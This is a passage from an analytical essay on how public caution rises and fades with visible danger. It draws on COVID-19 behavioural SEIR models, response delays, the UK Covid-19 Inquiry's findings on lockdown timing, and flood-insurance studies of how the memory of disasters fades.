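The choice of formula also changes the resting points, so the figures for κ = 0.2 are only an example. For R0 values of 1.5, 3 and 8, the formula of Weitz and colleagues gives 2.5, 10 and 35 deaths per million a day if the reaction is gradual, and 4.2, 5.9 and 8.1 if it is abrupt. In all three versions, a more contagious virus settles at a higher death rate.

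These formulas set no limit on caution. In them, people can always cut transmission further if enough of them are dying, so even a virus with an R0 of 8 has an equilibrium. To reach it, people would have to prevent seven in every eight infections, more than European countries managed on average at the height of the first wave.

### A lower peak and nearly the same total

Atkeson fitted his model to American deaths and then ran it with the reaction switched off. In that run, deaths peaked at more than 30,000 a day and the epidemic was over by the autumn of 2020. Actual daily deaths had stayed below 4,000 when he wrote in 2021. On his account, the reaction reduced the peak roughly tenfold and turned an epidemic of six to nine months into one that would have lasted two and a half years without vaccines.

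The reaction did much less to reduce total deaths. Without a vaccine, Atkeson's model gives 1.49 million American deaths with no reaction and 1.24 million with one. The totals are close because of immunity. R falls in proportion to the share of people who are immune, so the formula becomes R = R0 × S × exp(−κd), where S is the share of people who can still catch the disease. As the epidemic ends, deaths fall towards zero and caution disappears too. With an R0 of 3, R then stays below 1 only if S is below one third, so about two thirds of people have to catch the virus sooner or later if nothing else stops it.

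The reaction still saves some lives because it slows the epidemic. At full speed, an epidemic continues past the two-thirds threshold, because the many people who are infectious at that point go on to infect many others. A slower epidemic passes the threshold by less, which accounts for the difference of 250,000 deaths between Atkeson's two totals.

He also simulated an additional public effort in which masks, testing and similar measures reduced transmission by a further 40 percent from May 2020 to May 2022, regardless of how many people were dying. Deaths fell in the first year, but the five-year total was 1.22 million, almost the same as without these measures. A vaccination programme starting in January 2021 reduced the total to 595,000, and the two together reduced it to 302,000.

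The last two totals were far too low, since the official American count reached about 1.2 million. Atkeson had assumed that vaccination fully prevented illness and transmission. He called this assumption clearly optimistic, and the Delta and Omicron variants did infect many vaccinated people. But his comparison does not depend on the exact totals. The extra measures saved many lives in the long run only when a vaccine was coming.

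### Whether R really settled near 1

The economists Atkeson, Karen Kopecky and Tao Zha provided the best-known evidence for the loop in *Four Stylized Facts about COVID-19* (2020). They calculated R from the growth of daily deaths in many countries and American states. R varied widely between places at first, but it fell quickly and hovered around 1 almost everywhere after the first 30 days. They warned that anyone who ignores this pattern may give official measures too much credit, since R fell in much the same way under very different policies.

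Models in which people react to one another's infections are hard to solve, so Gans (2020), in *The Economic Consequences of R̂ = 1*, proposed that economists assume an R of 1 and work out what else must then be true. This makes it easier to see what extra measures do. A measure that cuts R0 from 3 to 2 leaves R at 1 once people have adjusted, but in the simple model above it lowers daily deaths from 5.5 to 3.5 per million.

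A later study of 187 countries, *Homeostatic behavioural response to COVID-19 infections returns R to a set-point* (2022), reports that the median of all daily estimates of R was 1, as one would expect if people responded to the infection numbers around them.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because much of the pattern follows from arithmetic. If each infection leads to the next after about five days, an R of 1.2 for a whole year would multiply daily infections about 600,000 times. An R of 0.8 would shrink them to less than a ten-millionth. Any disease that persists for a year without infecting everybody must therefore have an average R very close to 1, whatever the cause. Measles, for example, had an average R near 1 for centuries because most adults were immune.

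The pattern's early timing is more informative, because too few people were immune after 30 days to explain it. Immunity began to matter later in the year, but it was still far from enough to explain the pattern. Atkeson cites an official estimate that 83 million Americans, about a quarter of the population, had caught the virus by the end of 2020. That much immunity would lower an R of 3 only to about 2.25.

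Contact networks could make immunity more effective than this calculation implies. People who meet many others, such as bartenders, tend to catch a virus early and spread it widely. Once they are immune, the virus spreads less easily, and the epidemic can stall with fewer than two thirds infected. The virus can also run out of people to infect within a household or a circle of friends while most of the city is still susceptible. Martin expected many places to reach this "partial herd immunity", and Atkeson notes that models with realistic networks give more hopeful forecasts. But Atkeson also cites Manaus in Brazil, where the virus had infected a very large share of people, as evidence that the higher threshold is probably about right. Networks also cannot easily explain why R fell at the same time as people stopped going to shops.

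A shortage of tests could make R look closer to 1 than it was. If laboratories can process only a fixed number of tests a day, confirmed cases level off even while infections keep rising. Atkeson, Kopecky and Zha largely avoided this problem by counting deaths instead.

In the journal version, Atkeson, Kopecky and Zha (2024) weakened their earlier claim, reporting that growth rates "fluctuated substantially" around zero after the first month and that differences between places remained large. They had already found something similar in *Behavior and the Transmission of COVID-19* (Atkeson, Kopecky and Zha, 2020), where a simple feedback model matched the growth of deaths very well, but only when they added large shifts in transmission that the number of deaths did not explain. If the reaction had kept the same strength as in the first weeks, and nothing else had changed, deaths would have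 followed a different course.

The loop thus seems to be real, but it regulated the epidemic less precisely than a thermostat regulates a room. The American R had crossed 1 several times by the summer of 2020. In follow-up comments, Martin took this for one complete cycle of the control system and was surprised at how stable it was. By winter, deaths were far above their summer level.

### Pushing R well below 1

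Some governments got R well below 1. If each infection leads to the next after five days, new infections halve about every ten days at an R of 0.7, which was typical of the European lockdowns. At Wuhan's R of 0.4, they halve in less than four days.

The loop cannot keep R that low for long by itself, because caution fades as deaths fall. Keeping it there takes measures that continue even when hardly anyone is dying, such as a rule that the government refuses to relax, or a system for testing travellers and isolating the contacts of every known case. If R0 is 3 and such measures prevent more than two thirds of infections, R stays below 1 even with no deaths, and the outbreak dies out. Atkeson notes that a number of countries, many in Asia, kept infections low for a year in this way without giving up much economic activity.

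Martin describes the effects of planning and of the spontaneous reaction as additive, with people's fear holding R near 1 and any government foresight pushing it lower. This holds for the first few weeks, but Philipson's argument suggests that part of the gain will later disappear. Suppose that an outbreak with an R0 of 3 has settled at 5.5 deaths per million a day, and the government then introduces a permanent measure that prevents 40 percent of infections. R at first falls to 0.6. As deaths decline, people go out more, until R is back at 1 and deaths have settled at about 2.9 per million a day. The measure has nearly halved daily deaths, but it would have ended the outbreak if people had stayed as careful as before. The Danes over 70 who went shopping slightly more under lockdown may be a small example of this loss of caution.

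### What delay does

So far, the model assumes that people react at once to the true level of danger. In practice, they learn of it late. According to *Modeling the Dynamics of the Coronavirus SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic using Modified SIR Model* (2022), official case counts often leave out as many as nine infections in ten, so researchers usually consider deaths more reliable. But deaths come weeks after infection. Atkeson assumes an average of 30 days, with two weeks in hospital and two more before the death appears in the statistics. By then, the virus has passed through about six generations of infection.

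While people wait, the danger keeps growing. If it doubles at a steady rate, it multiplies during the response delay by

2^(delay / doubling time)

With a delay of 21 days, again only as an illustration, a danger that doubles every 7 days grows 8-fold before the reaction takes effect. One that doubles every 3 days grows 128-fold, and one that doubles every day grows about 2 million-fold. If one person in a million is infected at the start, then 8 in a million are infected when the reaction takes effect in the slowest case, and 128 in a million in the middle case. In the fastest case, that much growth would require about twice as many infections as there are people, so the outbreak runs its course before the reaction takes effect.

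A more contagious virus usually also spreads faster, so Martin's comparison of an R0 of 1.5 to 2 with an R0 of 8 combines both difficulties. The table separates them, assuming κ = 0.2, five days between infections and a 21-day response delay. All the figures are illustrative.

| R0 | Infections that people must prevent to bring R to 1 | Resting point (deaths per million a day) | Doubling time before anyone reacts | Growth during the delay |
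|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 2.0 | 8.5 days | 5.5-fold |
| 3 | 67% | 5.5 | 3.2 days | 100-fold |
| 8 | 88% | 10.4 | 1.7 days | 6,200-fold |

The resting point for an R0 of 8 is only about five times as high as for an R0 of 1.5, but growth during the delay is more than a thousand times as great. A population that could eventually live with the more contagious virus might still suffer a catastrophe in the first month. The speed of a danger therefore probably limits the MNM effect more than its size does, at least for dangers that grow exponentially.

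Real delays in 2020 were about this long. The thirteen European lockdowns discussed earlier began 13 to 24 days after infections had passed one per million inhabitants, and pressure on hospitals eased even later. If people had reacted only to deaths in their own country, the first wave would have been much worse. With a delay of 21 days and a doubling time of 3 days, a country that waited until deaths reached 5.5 per million a day would already have had enough infections to cause about 700 deaths per million a day three weeks later. Western countries avoided anything close to this partly because they had seen what was happening in Wuhan and northern Italy, while Wuhan had no earlier outbreak to learn from.

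### Waves and plateaus

Delay also makes the loop overshoot, as a cruise control would if it responded to the car's speed several minutes ago. People become cautious only once infections are well above the resting point, and deaths keep rising for weeks, which frightens people further. Infections then fall far below the resting point. By the time the death count reflects this and people relax, the next rise may already have begun.

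Weitz and colleagues tested this by adding a hospital stay between infection and death. When they lengthened the stay from 7 to 28 days, the swings in daily deaths grew larger. With short delays, deaths instead rose to a plateau and stayed there for months, although most people had not yet caught the virus. People who ended their precautions because the peak had passed would have faced almost as much danger as before.

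Martin's pessimists had ignored the caution that danger brings. Other forecasters were too optimistic because they overlooked how people relax as the danger recedes. Early forecasts by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which influenced American policy, assumed that deaths would fall as quickly as they had risen. If the peak was two weeks away, deaths would return to their current level in four weeks. But in many American states, deaths fell much more slowly than they had risen.

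Atkeson needed a 30-day delay in people's reaction to explain American deaths. Simpler models, in which people react immediately to infections, kept growth so close to zero after the first phase that he and others had to add large and frequent outside shocks to match the actual ups and downs. With the delay, he needed only four: the seasons, a more contagious variant, vaccines, and a weaker reaction from late 2020. In *A Parsimonious Behavioral SEIR Model of the 2020 COVID Epidemic* (Atkeson, 2021), he concludes that the weaker reaction, which he calls pandemic fatigue, caused most of the winter surge in both the United States and Britain. He says the close fit for these two countries is partly luck, and that the model did not fit some other places as well.

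Phone records contradict the simplest version of the loop. Weitz and colleagues compared deaths with people's movements in 17 American states up to June 2020. In nearly all the states, people began to go out more before deaths had peaked. If caution simply followed deaths, they should have moved least at the peak. Weitz and colleagues suggest that people had grown tired of staying at home but had also learned to make their outings safer, for example by wearing masks. Another possibility is that people were reacting to something that changes sooner than deaths, such as hospital admissions or the news. If so, the loop had a shorter delay than in either model.

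People may also react to different signals at different times. *Multivariable Behavioral Change Modeling of Epidemics in the Presence of Undetected Infections* (2025) estimated how alarmed people were in Miami and Montréal during two waves of COVID-19. In Miami's second wave, deaths influenced behaviour most. Alarm did not rise until mid-July, 40 to 50 days into the wave, when the death rate began to climb steeply. A model without behavioural change gave a constant R of 1.1 to 1.2 and missed both the faster spread at the start and the later fall below 1.

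### The cost of a week in the United States

Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020), in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, estimated how much the delay harmed Americans in the first wave. They used reported cases and deaths, and data on travel between counties, to work out how quickly the virus was spreading in each county each day. They then simulated the epidemic with the same fall in transmission beginning one or two weeks earlier.

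Their preprint estimated that if Americans had reacted one week earlier, they could have avoided about 35,000 deaths by 3 May, or 54 percent of the total. Reacting two weeks earlier would have prevented 89 percent. In the New York area, reacting one week earlier would have prevented 86 percent, which is what the doubling formula gives if infections there were doubling every two and a half days.

In a simulated second wave, every county relaxed restrictions on 4 May, R rose to 1.5, and people reacted two or three weeks later. Daily cases kept falling for almost two weeks after the relaxation because the counts still reflected earlier infections, so reopening would have looked safe. Reacting after three weeks instead of two led to about 32,000 more deaths by 1 July.

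Johns Hopkins' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, a review of the preprint, objected that Pei and colleagues treated all the measures together, so their results cannot show which ones mattered. It also considered the results relevant mainly to crowded cities. The feedback loop raises another difficulty. In the simulation, Americans are as cautious on 8 March as they really were on 15 March, although far fewer people have died. If caution depends on deaths, it would not have come a week earlier without some other cause, such as a government that acted on forecasts. An earlier reaction would also have meant fewer deaths in April and perhaps an earlier return to normal life, so some of the deaths avoided by 3 May would have come later.

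Studies of other countries give similar results. *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19* (2020) modelled the German epidemic, in which infections at first doubled about every two and a half days. According to *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, moving the restrictions by five days in either direction in this model changed the total number of cases at least threefold. The same review cites a model of the Chinese epidemic that gave about 41,000 cases by the end of April if the measures had begun five days earlier, and 352,000 if five days later.

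*Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found a much smaller effect of timing. On average, the date of an order changed the time cases and deaths took to peak by only about one day, though places that acted very late took considerably longer. But the date of a peak is a poor indicator of its height. The date of an order is also a poor indicator of when people reacted, since many Americans were already staying at home.

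### The timing condition

The same reasoning applies to dangers other than epidemics. Before a reaction can help, people have to notice the threat, agree that it calls for action, and carry the action out. All of this takes time. The reaction can prevent a catastrophe only if

time to notice + time to agree + time to act < warning time

where the warning time runs from the first clear sign of the threat to the point of no return, after which no reaction can prevent the catastrophe. Martin makes a similar point without the formula. Once the warning exceeds some minimum, which may seem far too short for governments that usually do nothing with their warnings, a late reaction still has a chance. Martin draws the lesson mainly for artificial intelligence, where even a little warning might be much better than none.

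In early 2020, governments took longer to agree on lockdowns than to carry them out. China locked down Wuhan on 23 January, which was a clear warning to other governments. Italy imposed its national lockdown 46 days later, and Britain followed two weeks after that. Once governments had decided, they closed schools and shops within days.

Waiting for better information would have used up even more of the warning time. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* notes that it sometimes helps to delay a measure while researchers learn more about a disease, but that the early spread of COVID-19 left effectively no time for this. Like anyone facing a fast-moving danger, governments had to either act on poor evidence, while the early hospital data were still misleading them, or react too late.

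The condition is less strict for an epidemic than for many other threats, because an epidemic has no single point of no return. There is a separate one for each person who catches the virus and dies. A country that reacts three weeks late loses many people but can still save the rest, so losses rise steeply with delay without becoming total. Other catastrophes have a sharper deadline. If an asteroid is heading for the Earth, a deflection mission that launches a month too late may achieve nothing.

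### Harm that comes all at once or cannot be undone

The feedback loop needs small harms that come before large ones. In March 2020, people could see from daily deaths how dangerous the virus had become, and they could correct their behaviour as each week's figures came in. If a catastrophe happens all at once, d stays at zero in the model until the day of the disaster, so R stays at R0 and people do not become cautious beforehand. They might still react to a near miss or an expert's warning, but they would have to imagine the danger because there would be no harm yet to measure.

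For the loop to work, caution must also curb the danger quickly. New infections stop rising within a week or two of people taking more care, but carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. If people cut emissions only when the heat becomes unbearable, they can stop the warming from getting worse, but they cannot quickly return to a climate in which they would feel safe.

Even a loop that works perfectly settles at a level of danger that people will tolerate. For COVID-19, that meant a steady number of deaths each day, which was terrible for the victims but survivable for humanity. For an existential risk, people would be tolerating some chance of the catastrophe itself. If fear kept that chance at 1 percent a year and people relaxed whenever it fell lower, humanity would have only about a 37 percent chance of avoiding the catastrophe for a century.

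## Why little is done beforehand and why caution fades afterwards

Until a danger does visible harm, only foresight can prompt people to protect against it, and once the harm stops, they lose their main reason to stay careful. Psychologists and economists have long studied both problems, mostly in floods and hurricanes, and they offer different explanations. A vivid warning might help people who prepare badly because they cannot picture the danger, but it will change little if given to politicians who prepare badly because voters don't reward prevention.

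### Dangers that nobody remembers

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can think of examples. This works fairly well for common events, which are easy to remember, and badly for rare ones. Davies and Roy-Stang (2025), who review biases that may affect decisions about advanced AI, point out that nobody can remember an event that caused human extinction, so people may underestimate unprecedented global risks. The same heuristic can lead people to overestimate a danger that fills the news, which may be one reason they reacted so strongly to COVID-19 once they did react.

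Normalcy bias is the tendency to assume that life will go on as usual, sometimes even after a disaster has begun. Amanda Ripley, in *The Unthinkable* (2008), cites interviews with nearly 900 people who escaped from the World Trade Center in 2001. On average they waited six minutes before heading for the stairs. Before a disaster, the bias can lead people to treat small hazards as the worst that can happen. For example, people who live behind a levee that stops ordinary floods may build on land that an extraordinary flood would cover.

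Europeans and Americans had drawn a similar lesson from recent epidemics. SARS, caused by a related coronavirus, spread to many countries in 2003. In a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), an expert recalls that it killed 774 people, cost about $40 billion and was over in six months. People with SARS were most infectious once they had symptoms, so isolating the sick was enough to end it. Bird flu in Vietnam the next year killed about 60 percent of the people who caught it, but it infected only about a hundred. The swine flu pandemic of 2009 was much milder than many officials had feared.

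Someone in London or New York who ignored every alarm from 2003 to 2019 would have come to no harm, so normalcy bias is hard to tell apart from sensible learning. The mistake was to learn how often alarms come true without also learning how much harm a single catastrophe could do.

Neither bias explains the officials' behaviour very well. Pandemic influenza had been at or near the top of the British government's public list of national risks since 2008, and the government had rehearsed for a flu pandemic in 2016. Its experts could picture a pandemic, and many had spent their careers doing so.

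### Voters reward relief, not prevention

Politicians may neglect prevention because it wins no votes. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra tested this in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). They combined records of disaster damage and federal spending in American counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. After allowing for the damage each county had suffered, they examined whether the president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief or more on preparing for disasters.

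Healy and Malhotra found that relief spending won votes, but they detected no such effect for preparedness spending. Federal spending followed the same pattern, averaging about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness from 1985 to 2004, a ratio of about 16 to 1. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

The $15 figure is uncertain because a few huge disasters cause much of the damage, and counties that apply for preparedness money may differ from those that don't. In 2005, the US National Institute of Building Sciences used a different method and estimated that federal grants for reducing hazards saved about $4 for every dollar spent. Even at that rate, the government was passing up a very good investment.

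Voters need not be foolish to reward relief more than prevention. Relief often arrives as money soon after a loss, and everyone can see who sent it. A politician who prevents a disaster completely may leave no evidence that there was anything to prevent. If a levee holds, few people know whether it saved the town or the river would have stayed within its banks anyway. Voters also cannot easily tell a useful project from a wasteful one.

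By contrast, a strong response to a visible danger increases support for a government. Damien Bol and colleagues surveyed people in 15 West European countries in March and April 2020 and found that lockdowns increased support for the party of the prime minister or president. The same voters can therefore give a government little reason to act early but good reason to act forcefully once people are afraid. Of the explanations for weak early action, this is the only one that also predicts that governments will act strongly later. But Healy and Malhotra studied local disasters and American presidents, and did not test whether voters treat pandemics the same way.

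### Denial as a first response

Terror management theory, which three American psychologists proposed in 1986, holds that people organise much of their lives around controlling their fear of death. Jamie Goldenberg and Jamie Arndt applied it to illness in 2008 as the terror management health model. In this model, people who consciously think about death try to get rid of the thought. They may deny the danger or do something to reduce it.

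In *The contagion of mortality*, Courtney, Goldenberg and Boyd (2020) adapted the model to pandemics. They suggest that people may first respond to a health threat by denying it. Their examples include the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, who said on 3 March 2020 that he had shaken hands with COVID-19 patients, and the presidents of Brazil and the United States, who were still comparing the disease to flu later that month. People are more likely to protect themselves if they have something simple and effective to do. Keeping away from other people is harder than washing one's hands and disrupts a whole society, so denial is more likely when people are advised to keep apart.

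The model also offers an explanation for why caution fades. When people feel they have dealt with the danger, or have got used to it, they stop consciously thinking about death, but it continues to influence them. They then cling more firmly to whatever gives their lives meaning. For some Americans this was personal freedom, which might explain the protests against restrictions in spring 2020. For others it was doing the right thing, such as wearing a mask in public.

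This theory would fit the MNM effect well, since it alone would explain denial, protection and relapse. But Courtney and colleagues offer predictions and illustrations, not new data, and their model is compatible with almost any behaviour. It does not specify how much danger turns denial into action, which a forecaster would need to know. The politicians' statements also do not prove that they were afraid of death. Johnson may have wanted to reassure people, or believed that the risk was small.

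The parent theory also has a poor recent record. A 2010 review of 277 experiments reported that reminding people of death had a fairly large average effect. But *Many Labs 4* (2022), by Richard Klein and colleagues, repeated a classic experiment in 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants and could not reproduce the result. In the original, Americans who had written about their own deaths became more favourable to a writer who praised the United States than to one who criticised it. The repeat failed to show this whether or not the original researchers had advised the laboratory. Replying to an earlier version of the paper, defenders of the theory said that some laboratories had recruited too few people, and that the effect appeared when they excluded those laboratories.

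That experiment tested patriotism, not the denial of illness, so its failure does not refute the health model. The failure still makes the theory a weak basis for predicting how a population will behave. People certainly played down the danger in early 2020, but one can explain this without an unconscious fear of death.

### Britain in February and March 2020

Britain has the most detailed official account of a late response. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its findings on political decisions in November 2025. It summed up the response of the British government and the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland as "too little, too late".

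The government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) first met about the virus on 22 January 2020. Scientists soon knew that China had far more serious cases than it was reporting and that the virus had spread beyond China. Ministers also knew the reasonable worst case, in which up to 80 percent of the population would catch the virus and a great many would die. They did not speed up their preparations, and Hallett's *Module 2 Report* calls February "a lost month".

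Ministers took some comfort from mistaken assurances that Britain was well prepared, and they had too few tests to see how far the virus had spread. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, it was clear by 13 March that there were several times as many cases as previously estimated, and that the plan to slow the virus without stopping it could overwhelm hospitals. On 16 March the government advised people to avoid unnecessary contact and to stay at home if anyone in the household had symptoms. It ordered a national lockdown on 23 March. None of the UK's four governments had planned for a lockdown or had a strategy for ending one.

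The people in charge had been warned, and even had a worst-case figure, but they still waited until the danger was close. This resembles Martin's phase transition, except that the estimates had worsened between February and mid-March, so ministers were responding to new information as well as to old warnings they had not taken seriously.

#### The fear that people would tire

Some of the delay came from a prediction about the public that became known as "behavioural fatigue". On 9 March, England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, told a press conference that if the government acted too early, people would understandably become tired and find it hard to keep going through the peak. The Independent's *Government delayed lockdown over fears of ‘behavioural fatigue’* names Whitty among the people who promoted the idea. It also quotes Robert West, a psychologist on the government's behavioural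 science group, SPI-B, who said that the term had not come from SPI-B and did not exist in the scientific literature. In mid-March, more than 600 behavioural scientists signed an open letter asking the government for its evidence.

Another witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) attributes the initial delay to fears of behavioural fatigue, which it links to a view of the public as irrational and unable to cope with risk. Elster's "younger siblings" fit this description well. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, notes that separate teams were advising on behaviour and communication, which sometimes left nobody accountable for the advice, including that on fatigue.

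SAGE's advisers had another reason to wait besides fatigue. Their minutes for 13 March record a unanimous view that completely suppressing the virus would cause a second peak once the measures ended. This forecast was largely right, since Britain had a second, deadlier wave. The advisers correctly saw that a strong reaction would not last, but they wrongly treated this as a reason to delay it while infections were doubling every few days.

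The public was much more willing to comply than the government had feared. Christopher Jarvis and colleagues at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine surveyed 1,356 British adults the day after the lockdown was announced. Respondents reported an average of 2.8 contacts a day, compared with 10.8 in a survey from before the pandemic. The researchers estimated that this drop would reduce R from 2.6 to about 0.6. Hallett concludes that the "Stay at Home" message, which communications staff in the prime minister's office had devised without help from behavioural scientists, was effective at getting people to comply.

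Schubert's sleepwalk bias usually harms only the forecaster. In this case, however, the forecasters were advising the government, and they helped delay the reaction by underestimating how much people would react.

#### What the last week cost

Hallett says the evidence suggests that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48 percent, or about 23,000. This matches a model by Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London (2021), who estimated that an earlier lockdown would have cut deaths from 48,600 to 25,600. Their 95 percent interval for the lower figure is 15,900 to 38,400, which corresponds to about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths avoided.

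If infections double every three and a half days, acting a week earlier should prevent three quarters of them. The estimate for England is smaller, probably because people had already begun to keep apart after the advice of 16 March, which slowed the growth of infections in the week before the lockdown.

Critics think even 48 percent is far too high. An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) calls the figure "simply not credible", because a large meta-analysis found that lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by only about 3 percent on average. The meta-analysis, by Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke, is controversial. It also compares compulsory measures with a policy of recommendations alone, which reveals little about the effect of introducing the same measures a week earlier.

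The objection still points to a weakness in both the estimate and the American simulation by Pei and colleagues. Both assume that people's own caution would also have come a week earlier. A lockdown announcement is itself frightening, so it probably would have brought much of that caution forward, but the model cannot show this.

Hallett's own wording is more cautious than most headlines about her findings. She says the delay "may have cost lives", and that a compulsory lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary if the advice of 16 March had come earlier. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports* page records that in February 2026 the head of the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees the use of official statistics in Britain, wrote to the Inquiry about how it had presented the modelling.

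#### The same mistake in the autumn

By September 2020, the UK had better tests, better data and recent memories of a disaster. A second wave was widely expected, but the governments were late again. England introduced weak local restrictions and did not lock down until 5 November. A short lockdown in late September or early October might have made the November one shorter or unnecessary. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed stricter measures, but did not impose them until 23 October. In Northern Ireland, where the parties in government were quarrelling, restrictions lapsed for a week, and cases rose by 25 percent. All four governments then kept their plans to relax the rules for Christmas while a more contagious variant was spreading, and changed them only when infections had become critical.

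The availability heuristic does not easily explain the second delay, because people in Britain could readily think of a deadly epidemic in October 2020. Politicians' incentives explain it better, since an early lockdown would have imposed obvious hardship on voters to prevent deaths that had not yet happened. Fatigue and hope for a vaccine may also have contributed.

Scotland, by contrast, quickly imposed strict local measures in the autumn and avoided a national lockdown until the winter. And when the Delta variant arrived in spring 2021, all four governments delayed reopening so that more people could be vaccinated first. This suggests governments can learn to act earlier, but they took two waves to do so, and vaccines made the choice much easier. They still had no detailed plan for a variant that could escape immunity. Omicron, which partly escaped immunity, led to more than 30,000 British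 deaths between November 2021 and June 2022. Hallett thinks the result would have been disastrous if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants.

### How caution fades

Caution can fade for two reasons. People may relax because the danger has fallen, which is how the feedback loop works and is often sensible. They may also relax while the danger stays the same, because they have forgotten it or grown tired of protecting themselves. Floods help separate the two reasons because one flood hardly changes the chance of another.

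In *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014), Justin Gallagher studied large floods across the United States from 1990 to 2007. He compared the yearly number of flood insurance policies in flooded communities with that in other communities. The number of policies rose by about 9 percent after a flood, then declined steadily until the effect disappeared after about nine years. In communities that stayed dry but received the same television stations as flooded ones, the increase was about a third as large.

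Homeowners bought insurance after a flood and later dropped it, so they had neither known the true risk all along nor learned anything lasting from the flood. Gallagher found that their behaviour best fitted a model in which people learn from experience but give less and less weight to older events, either because they forget them or because newcomers never knew of them.

Carolyn Kousky (2017) found that hurricanes raised the number of flood insurance policies by about 7 percent and that the effect was gone within three years. Some of this increase came from a federal rule requiring people who receive certain disaster aid to buy flood insurance, rather than from greater caution. Many people drop flood insurance even when they haven't been through a disaster. Erwann Michel-Kerjan and colleagues (2012) found that American households typically kept a flood policy for only two to four years,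 less time than they usually stay in the same home.

Memories of the worst floods last longer, but not indefinitely. Václav Fanta and colleagues (2019) used nine centuries of records to study where people founded nearly 1,300 settlements near the Vltava and its tributaries, in what is now the Czech Republic. After the most extreme floods, people built new settlements farther from the water and higher up. About 25 years later, roughly a generation, they were building close to the river again. The caution therefore seems to have faded as a new generation replaced the people who had seen the flood.

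#### Pandemic fatigue

The evidence from COVID-19 is harder to interpret because the danger kept changing. Anna Petherick and colleagues (2021) analysed surveys from 14 countries between March and December 2020. People reported less physical distancing as the year went on, but more mask-wearing. Distancing makes people lose company and often income, while wearing a mask is easy and soon becomes a habit. Fatigue therefore affected the hardest precautions most, and people partly replaced them with easier ones.

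Government orders also seem to have become less effective over time. Patricio Goldstein, Eduardo Levy Yeyati and Luca Sartorio compared about 150 countries in *Lockdown Fatigue* (2021) and found that strict measures reduced deaths much less after about four months. This agrees with Atkeson's explanation of the winter surge.

Even so, few people gave up. Stephen Reicher and John Drury, psychologists who advised the British government, wrote in the *BMJ* in January 2021 that surveys showed more than 90 percent of people following the rules most of the time. The main exception was self-isolation, which many people could not afford. Fatigue was only partial and took months to set in, rather than the weeks Whitty had predicted in March 2020.

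Other things can look like fatigue. A UK government paper of February 2021 discusses "alert fatigue", in which people stop keeping up with advice because it changes too often. Some people also stopped obeying out of anger. After the press reported in late 2021 that officials had held parties in Downing Street during lockdown, almost half of poll respondents said they were unlikely to follow restrictions at Christmas, according to the BBC.

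SPI-B's *Sustaining behaviours to reduce SARS-CoV-2 transmission* (2021) stated with high confidence that people would not keep up their precautions as legal restrictions ended unless the government took several coordinated steps to help them. By then vaccination had made the virus much less dangerous to most British adults, so much of the relaxation that followed was reasonable.

### Did the memory of SARS help?

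If caution fades within a decade or a generation, places hit by SARS in 2003 should still have been somewhat cautious in 2020. Hong Kong, where SARS killed 299 people, reacted early. Benjamin Cowling and colleagues (2020) surveyed residents between 20 and 23 January, as the city confirmed its first cases of COVID-19. About 75 percent were already wearing masks in public and 61 percent were avoiding crowds. By mid-February the figures were 98 and 90 percent. On 31 December 2019, the day China first reported the outbreak to WHO, Taiwan began checking passengers arriving from Wuhan.

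Hong Ru, Endong Yang and Kunru Zou looked for the same pattern across countries in *Combating the COVID-19 Pandemic: The Role of the SARS Imprint* (2021). They found that in countries that had experienced SARS, people searched online for information about COVID-19 sooner, and governments acted sooner, than in other countries.

The comparison has serious confounders. Most of the places that SARS struck hard are in East Asia, close to Wuhan and with many travellers from China, so their people had more reason to worry in January 2020 whether or not they remembered SARS. Many of them already wore masks when they had a cold. Courtney and colleagues attribute South Korea's quick response to its collectivist culture. But South Korea had also had an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, in 2015, with 186 cases and 38 deaths. Afterwards it changed its laws so that laboratories could start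 using new tests quickly in an emergency. We therefore can't tell from South Korea's success alone how much was due to culture, memory or law.

China and Canada show that experience with one epidemic is not enough to ensure an early response to the next. China had more SARS cases than any other country and built a national disease-reporting system afterwards, yet local officials in Wuhan reprimanded doctors who warned of COVID-19. SARS killed 44 people in Canada, nearly all of them in the Toronto area. Ontario then stockpiled masks and other supplies for the next epidemic, but in 2017 the province's auditor general reported that more than 80 percent of the stockpile had expired. Canada imposed its main restrictions in mid-March 2020, at about the same time as countries that SARS had barely affected.

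Much of Taiwan and South Korea's advantage probably came from institutions they had set up after an earlier epidemic. Taiwan created a command centre for epidemics in 2004, and its staff could use it in 2020 whether or not they were still afraid. This qualifies Martin's view that the effect offers little help against dangers that need lasting restraint. A brief reaction can leave lasting protection if people turn it into laws, offices and budgets while they are still alarmed. They then have to keep paying for that protection, as the expired masks in Ontario show.

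### Preparedness since COVID-19

The years since the pandemic are a direct test of how long that willingness lasts. In December 2021, WHO's member countries agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty, and they adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as the first of its kind and legally binding, but it does not bind any country yet.

The negotiators had left the hardest part for an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and would get fair access to the products companies develop from them. Gazeta News' *Pandemias* (2026) reports that participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to 20 percent of their vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic, for distribution according to need. Countries cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex,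 and 60 must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

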